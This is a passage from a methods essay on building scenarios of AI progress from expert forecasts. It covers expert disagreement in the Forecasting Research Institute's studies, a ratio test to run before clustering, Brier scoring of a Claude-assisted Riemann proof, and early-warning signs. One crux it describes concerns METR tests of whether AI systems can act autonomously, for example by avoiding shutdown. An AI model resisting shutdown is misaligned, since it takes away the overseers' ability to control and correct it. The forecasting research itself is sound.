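The disputes of late 2026 suggest that AI researchers, too, disagree about effects. METR and Tadepalli both accept that Anthropic's progress sped up, but they disagree about how much of that speedup AI caused. If AI did twice as much research next year while computing power stayed the same, they would presumably forecast different gains. Kaplan and Pachocki both know roughly how much computing power the leading laboratories use, but they give different weight to what it achieves.

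However, a few prominent people can't stand in for a panel of experts, and those who argue in public may disagree more than their colleagues do. A larger version of the pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute could add questions about computing power and new methods, and compare how much participants' forecasts differ before and after they assume each condition.

### Camps that argued for months

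Experts who disagree about effects might come to agree if they had time to discuss them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this at least twice, though its questions were about catastrophic risk, not the speed of progress.

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the first section, in which specialists and superforecasters failed to converge on AI. Between June and October 2022, its 169 participants also forecast risks from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

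Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, blamed the quality of the discussion. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. If he is right, the tournament shows mainly that people don't converge when few of them know the subject well.

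The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, so a researcher can't use this record to choose between the two groups' views of which developments would lead to which others.

In the institute's second, much more intensive attempt, 11 people sceptical of AI risk worked with 11 who were concerned about it for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments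 well.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the median was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. The sceptics had little to do with the fall from 25%, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

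The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was about tests METR (then called ARC Evals) runs to see whether AI systems can operate on their own, for instance by avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

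The example of X and Y helps explain why the figure is so low. They gave growth in computing power the same probability, so learning about it left their expected gap at 30 points. The expected gap stays the same for any crux if both people agree on how likely each answer is and the more worried one stays more worried whatever the answer. A crux narrows the expected gap mainly when the two camps predict different answers, as U and V did. The 5% therefore suggests very little of the disagreement was about what would happen by 2030, at least on the matters these questions covered.

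Rosenberg and colleagues found larger differences over the long term. The camps disagreed about when AI would far exceed human abilities in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. So much of the original gap came from disagreement about how soon disaster might come and how complete it would be.

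Some of the disagreement came from broader differences in outlook than any single question about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and they gave more weight to arguments with several steps.

General beliefs, such as the belief that the world changes slowly, are a problem for scenario building because they can affect every conditional forecast an expert makes. An expert who holds this belief may doubt that computing power, new methods or automated research will lead to AGI soon. Adding another dimension will not remove this disagreement, because no event by 2030 would show whether the belief is true.

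The collaboration involved only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed so strongly. A typical panel of AI experts would include many people with views in between, and questions about the speed of progress are closer to what people can observe by 2030. Cruxes about computing power might well therefore close more than 5% of a gap between experts' forecast dates for AGI.

### How much the experts' differences can explain

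Clustering can help only with uncertainty that comes from differences between experts. If every expert gave the same wide range of dates, clustering would find no distinct groups.

Murphy and colleagues looked at all the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that let people express their uncertainty. They found that 51% of the variation came from disagreement between forecasters and 49% from the uncertainty of individual forecasters.

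Clustering cannot remove the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Even if a researcher sorted the LEAP experts so well that everyone in a cluster gave the same forecast, the variance within a cluster would still be 49% of the total on average. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the typical spread would be about 70% as large as before. A scenario built from such a cluster should therefore allow for a wide range of outcomes, since a single date for AGI would suggest far more certainty than the experts expressed.

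Among the economists in Karger and colleagues' study, individual uncertainty accounts for 84% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030, so perfect clusters would reduce the spread by only 9%. The result probably differs from LEAP's because many of LEAP's questions are about AI itself, while growth also depends on recessions, wars and elections, whose effects no economist can rule out. Forecasts of AGI are likely to be closer to LEAP's even split between individual uncertainty and disagreement, so clustering could still explain a reasonable amount of their variation.

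But neither figure shows whether the experts split into groups with similar views, or whether they disagree about conditions or about effects. A researcher has to find that out for her own panel.

### A test to run before clustering

The simplest check is whether experts' forecasts vary less when they all assume the same condition. If so, the experts were mainly disagreeing about whether that condition would hold. If not, assuming it hasn't settled their disagreement.

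The researcher takes every pair of experts and calculates G, the average gap between their unconditional forecasts. For each condition s of a driver, she then calculates Gₛ, the average gap between their forecasts if s holds. The ratio is

R = (Σₛ wₛ × Gₛ) / G,

where wₛ is the panel's average probability for condition s. For U and V, both conditional gaps are zero, so R is 0. For X and Y, R is (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0)/30 = 1. For A and B it has no value, because their unconditional gap is zero, and in a whole panel such pairs push R above 1.

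The published figures for economic growth allow a rough version of this test, with the width of the middle half of the forecasts replacing the average gap. The economists' widths are 1.0 percentage point overall and 0.7, 0.8 and 1.6 for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Weighting those three by the economists' average probabilities gives 0.87, so R is about 0.9. The superforecasters' widths are 0.6 overall and 0.7, 0.9 and 2.0 for the same three scenarios, so their R is about 1.6.

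A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP ran in February 2026, gave a similar result. Karger and colleagues report that the middle half of the 231 experts' overall growth forecasts for 2030 spanned 0.9 percentage points. The range was also 0.9 points when the experts assumed slow AI progress, and it widened to 1.5 points for moderate progress and 3.0 for rapid progress. None of these assumptions brought the experts' growth forecasts closer together. The simple ratio thus leads to the same conclusion as the variance decomposition, without fitting curves or dropping inconsistent forecasts.

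Researchers could also try the test on the sceptics and the concerned, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include each participant's camp and conditional forecasts for every crux.

A researcher studying AI progress should calculate R separately for each driver, which requires only the answers to the questionnaire recommended earlier. Here are invented results for a panel of 30 experts forecasting AGI by 2035.

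| Driver whose condition the experts assume | Average gap between experts | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | – |
| New methods | 12 points | 0.4 |
| AI doing AI research | 21 points | 0.7 |
| Speed of adoption | 30 points | 1.0 |
| Computing power | 33 points | 1.1 |

These experts mostly agree about what would happen with or without a new method, so the scenarios should differ mainly in whether one arrives. The scenario builder can group the experts by how likely they think a new method is, and each group should accept the content of the other's scenario.

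R can be near 1 either because the experts dispute what a driver does, as X and Y do, or because they all think it does nothing. To tell which, she should look at how much each expert's forecast changes from one condition to another. If hardly anyone's forecast of AGI changes with the speed of adoption, she can leave adoption out of the clustering and bring it back when she writes about jobs and growth. If some forecasts rise by 60 points when computing power grows and others fall by 20, the experts disagree about its effect, as A and B do, and she should cluster on the size and direction of the change.

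She should also check whether some experts are simply more doubtful about everything. Suppose one expert gives 50%, 40% and 20% under three conditions and another gives 40%, 30% and 10%. They are ten points apart each time, but they agree about how much each condition matters. Subtracting each expert's own average from their answers removes this kind of gap. If little disagreement remains, the experts share one theory of progress and differ mainly in how optimistic they are, so one set of scenarios is enough, with an optimistic and a cautious date for each.

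Inconsistent answers and extreme forecasts can both distort the ratio. Conditional questions are unfamiliar, and people may answer them less consistently than ordinary ones. If two experts hold identical views but each expert's answers vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gap between their answers will be about 11 points. Repeating a few questions later in the survey shows how large this noise is. Forecasts close to 0% or 100% have the opposite effect and can make disagreement look small. Experts who say 1% and 5% are only four points apart, although one thinks the outcome is five times as likely as the other does. Asking for median dates as well as probabilities helps.

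With a small panel, R is also uncertain. The researcher can estimate how uncertain by resampling the experts, as she would to test clusters. If R ranges from 0.5 to 1.2 across the resamples, she can't yet tell which kind of disagreement she has, and a few follow-up interviews would be more useful than a cluster analysis.

When splitting a driver's conditions further doesn't resolve the experts' disagreement about its effects, the method can still produce scenarios, but the clusters will represent rival theories. Each theory then needs a scenario for each condition. For A and B, that means four scenarios, one for growth and one for a stall under each theory. A reader who learns that computing power has stalled can rule out the two growth scenarios. The two stall scenarios still predict opposite outcomes, and the reader can tell which is right only from what the laboratories achieve after the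 stall.

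## Checking scenarios against events

There is no agreed way to score a scenario's overall accuracy. A scenario for 2040 might, for example, get computing power right, politics wrong and the date of AGI nearly right. Its individual forecasts and conditions are easier to check, provided that each has a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

A researcher can check a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If computing power keeps growing, she can check Expert A's forecast of an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and Expert B's 40% against what happens, but she will never learn whether A's 20% or B's 60% was the better forecast for a stall in computing power.

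### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the expert gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so an expert has to average less than 0.25 to beat someone who says 50% to everything.

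The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the expert gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is again better.

On both scores, an expert does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 20% chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she says 10% instead, it is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17, which is worse.

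The two scores penalize confident mistakes differently. Suppose an event happens after one expert gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 5%. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.98 and 0.90, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 3.0. The logarithmic score therefore separates experts better on unlikely events, but it gives an infinite penalty for a single forecast of 0% for something that happens.

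### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median of 20% for 2030. A quarter of the experts said at least 50%, and another quarter said 10% or less.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis was one of the six prize problems that were unsolved when the survey ran. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that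 it was correct.

Before scoring anyone, the researcher has to check the question's wording, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce in full. The answer is yes if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports a solution by AI or by people who testify to substantial help from it. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

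In the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided the work to a promising setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The rule concerns the AI-assisted part of his solution, which is a different argument from the one another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has been writing without AI. A sceptic on the panel could still cite Masullo's proof, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as an unfinished 900-page draft.

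The institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules dated from before AI, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules also require a wait of at least two years, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains. LEAP's question doesn't require a prize, so the natural reading is that the answer will be yes for all three dates, although neither the institute nor the panel has officially confirmed this. These are the Brier scores if the answer is yes for all three.

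| Deadline | Forecast at the edge of the bottom quarter | Median forecast | Forecast at the edge of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% (score 0.94) | 10% (0.81) | 20% (0.64) |
| End of 2030 | 10% (0.81) | 20% (0.64) | 50% (0.25) |
| End of 2040 | 30% (0.49) | 60% (0.16) | 81% (0.04) |

One proof settles all three rows, so a researcher who averaged them into an expert's record would count the same success or failure three times.

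Metaculus (2024) poses a slightly different question, which is when an AI system "operating independently" will solve a Millennium Prize Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of its 17 forecasters is December 2035. Alpöge's proof doesn't qualify because he directed the work and released it on his own website. Someone could consistently have given a high probability on the LEAP question and a late date on the Metaculus one.

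### What one proof says about a camp

Suppose the experts form two clusters, one giving an event a 50% chance for 2030 and the other 10%. If the event happens, the first cluster gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.81, where lower is better. This is only weak evidence about which group understands AI better. If the true chance was 50%, the event was just as likely not to happen, and the 10% cluster would then have scored 0.01 and looked far better than the other.

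Having more questions makes it much easier to tell which cluster forecasts better. Suppose two clusters give probabilities of 50% and 10% on each of ten unrelated questions, and the true probability is 50% each time. The 10% cluster then gets the better average score only about 5% of the time, and the two tie about 12% of the time. But questions about AI are rarely unrelated. If AI turns out to be unexpectedly good at mathematics, it will probably exceed the forecasts on several mathematics questions at once, so ten results may provide only as much evidence as two or three unrelated ones.

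The proof is even weaker evidence about the experts' reasons. In the *Wave 2* report, many of the high forecasters cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a prize problem, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. The Riemann proof came from a different company and concerned a different problem, so these experts were right about the outcome, but their reason had little to do with it.

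Most high forecasters also thought that improved versions of existing language models would be enough, especially when paired with tools such as Lean and with human mathematicians. Alpöge worked in much this way. Many low forecasters thought AI would need entirely new architectures. The proof counts against that view, but outsiders can't treat it as a refutation without knowing how Anthropic built the internal version of Claude that he used.

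Other forecasters who gave low probabilities did not doubt AI's abilities. They argued that the two-year wait made it almost impossible for anyone to receive a prize by 2027 or 2030. A Brier score of 0.81 may show only that they misread the question. Before using scores to judge a cluster, the researcher should read its members' rationales and set aside forecasts like these.

It is also unclear how far success in mathematics extends to other work. Understanding AI suggests that the same systems might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is as consistent with a scenario in which AI transforms research but leaves most office jobs unchanged as with one in which it transforms everything.

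### The 2022 scenarios in late 2026

The four scenarios that Kilian and colleagues derived from their 2022 survey are harder to score because their likelihood ratings aren't probabilities and most of their conditions have no deadline. But some conditions are specific enough to compare with events.

| Condition | Scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays about as capable as in 2022 | *Balancing Act* | Contradicted |
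| The leading AI companies lose their dominance in innovation | *Balancing Act* | Contradicted |
| A few leading companies control advanced AI | *Accelerating Change*, *Shadow Intelligent Networks* | Fits so far |
| AI becomes superintelligent within minutes to days | *Emergence* | Hasn't happened, but still could |
| Advanced AI first appears in Asia | *Emergence* | Open, though American companies produced the Riemann results |
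| Advanced AI arrives between 2042 and 2062 | *Accelerating Change*, *Shadow Intelligent Networks* | Open |

*Balancing Act* has fared worst, since progress has been more than marginal. When Kilian and colleagues wrote it, they cited Google's PaLM model as a milestone because it could explain its reasoning. Four years later, AI has helped prove a hypothesis that mathematicians had worked on since 1859.

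In the scenario, scattered researchers and online communities also take over from the big companies. Instead, OpenAI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and Anthropic proved the full one in November. The day before the full proof, Anthropic held the largest stock market flotation in history, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). The old leaders arguably lost some ground to Anthropic, which was a young company in 2022, but the scenario describes them losing it to researchers and online communities, not to another company.

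The respondents deserve some credit for rating "low capability" the least likely of the four capability levels, at 0.27, which is about 13% of the total for all four (2.06). The weakness was in the method, which gave this condition its own scenario.

Events haven't contradicted the other three scenarios, partly because these scenarios are hard to contradict. *Emergence* could come true at any time before 2042. *Accelerating Change* and *Shadow Intelligent Networks* share so many conditions that most news affects them equally. One difference is that *Shadow Intelligent Networks* requires a "hybrid" of current methods and something extra, but the terms are defined so loosely that reasoning models could count as either hybrid or current.

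### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. The older evidence on AI timelines is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions that found experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed.

The best record on shorter questions comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the tournament was partly meant to learn whether short-term accuracy is linked to long-term forecasts. On the short-term questions discussed in the previous section, specialists and superforecasters were both more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress and overestimated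 improvements in climate technology.

The newest results for AI show the same pattern. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists about METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks (in hours of human work) that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours.

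On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by December. The result had also already passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours.

The same survey asked when the record would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings, so at that pace a model would reach eight hours in early 2027. This forecast is worth watching because the answer will come soon and the trend's date is years earlier than the median expert's.

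Early results can't show whether experts underestimate everything about AI, because questions about benchmarks and mathematics get answers sooner than questions about jobs, growth and adoption. AI has also improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. Experts could be too cautious about what AI can do and too optimistic about how fast businesses will use it, and the record so far would show only the first error.

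### Do the camps last?

If experts change their minds every few months, a scenario built on one survey could soon be out of date. LEAP has begun to repeat its questions, so researchers can see which experts change their answers. In the April and May 2026 survey, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time, nine months after the first, on a scale from 5 (a leading brand of windscreen wipers) to 10 (the rise of humans).

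Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups expected more from AI than before, and the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

Individual answers changed less consistently. While 74% of panellists stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% (roughly 40 people) raised theirs by more than a point and 11% (roughly 29) lowered theirs by more than a point. Many panellists therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same nine months of news.

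These figures don't show whether camps persist, because experts and superforecasters are professional groups that each contain many views. The AGI medians from the same survey, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, don't show this either, because LEAP hadn't asked that question before. To find out, the researcher would need to know each person's cluster in both surveys. Averages alone can mislead her, as this invented example with an early and a late camp shows.

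| | Early camp's average date | Late camp's average date | Members who switched camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 2032 | 2056 | – |
| Second survey, if everyone moves together | 2030 | 2054 | None |
| Second survey, if the camps converge | 2036 | 2048 | None |
| Second survey, if people change sides | 2032 | 2056 | Half |

In the last row, the averages look stable even though half the panel has changed its mind. If all the experts shift their forecasts together, the camps still reflect a real disagreement, but their dates need updating.

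Prominent forecasters seem to move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that in 2025 only one of the people it tracks, Benjamin Todd, moved his forecast earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. These people read the same news and often each other, so their agreement about the direction of a change is weaker evidence than agreement among people working separately.

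When forecasts shift together, a label such as "the 2032 camp" may be wrong within a year. This is a reason to describe clusters by their views of the drivers, as in "the camp that thinks scaling suffices", because such labels can still apply after the dates change.

### Signs that separate scenarios

An early sign is an observable event that should change how likely the reader thinks each scenario is. It can do this only if the scenarios give it different probabilities. For two scenarios,

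new odds = old odds × P(sign | first scenario) / P(sign | second scenario).

If the two probabilities are equal, the odds stay the same, however dramatic the news is.

The table shows invented probabilities that four signs will appear by the end of 2028.

| Sign | Scaling suffices | A new method takes over | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models score higher on standard tests | 98% | 95% | 90% |
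| AI completes software projects of several weeks alone | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Training runs of $10 billion improve results only on familiar kinds of task | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| Computing power stops growing, but AI keeps improving fast | 3% | 30% | 3% |

Suppose a reader starts by thinking the three scenarios equally likely. Higher test scores would shift the probabilities only to 35%, 34% and 32%, so they barely help distinguish the scenarios, even though they would make headlines. If AI completes long software projects alone, the stall scenario falls to 7% and the other two rise to 47% each. The Riemann proof is likewise strong evidence against a stall, but it doesn't help much in choosing between Expert A's theory of progress and Expert B's.

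If the third sign appears as well, the probability of the new-method scenario rises to 75% and the other two fall to 12.5% each. This calculation multiplies the probabilities in each column, which is correct only if the signs are independent within each scenario. Two signs that measure nearly the same thing, such as two coding tests, should count as one.

A sign that fails to appear is also evidence. If AI still can't complete those software projects alone by the end of 2028, the probability of the stall scenario rises from 33% to 60%. The sign needs a deadline, because otherwise people who expect it can always say it is still coming.

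The probabilities should come from the panel. The researcher can ask each expert to assume a scenario and forecast how likely the sign is, much as the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists to forecast AI-related risks under specified futures. In a pilot with the institute, METR did the reverse and asked what would follow from hypothetical signs.

The scenario builder can use an expert's estimate of how a sign would change a scenario's probability to calculate how likely the expert thinks the sign is with and without that scenario. Suppose an expert gives the scaling scenario a 40% chance, thinks a sign has a 30% chance of appearing, and would raise the scenario to 60% if it did. The expert must then give the sign a 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 45% chance if scaling suffices and a 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 20% chance if it doesn't.

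Experts' rationales are a good source of signs to check, especially when experts give similar forecasts for different reasons. In LEAP's fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some forecasters saw high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue sharply without extra staff. Another year of building data centres would fit both accounts, but revenue per employee at companies that use AI agents heavily would distinguish them.

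### When a sign should lead to a review

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They write that either event would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios with long timelines.

Both triggers separate fast futures from slow ones much better than they separate theories of what drives progress. The second also needs a more exact definition. Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, mentioned earlier, may not show how close that trigger is to being met, because "leads" and "substantially automates" could mean quite different things. A trigger's definition should include the measure, the source of the data, the deadline and the person who decides whether the trigger has been met.

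The same review warns against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

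A trigger for a review avoids most of these problems because it commits people only to reconsidering their plans. The evidence they consider should depend on the decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it, while help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, as long as governments have built the programmes in advance. A planner concerned with jobs might therefore keep her plans unchanged after the Riemann proof, while one responsible for computer security might review hers the same week.

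In a review, the researcher should ask the same experts the same questions again. She should also ask how likely they had thought the sign was under each scenario, and compare their answers with what they wrote before it appeared. People tend to remember having expected whatever happened, so she needs their original probabilities on file.
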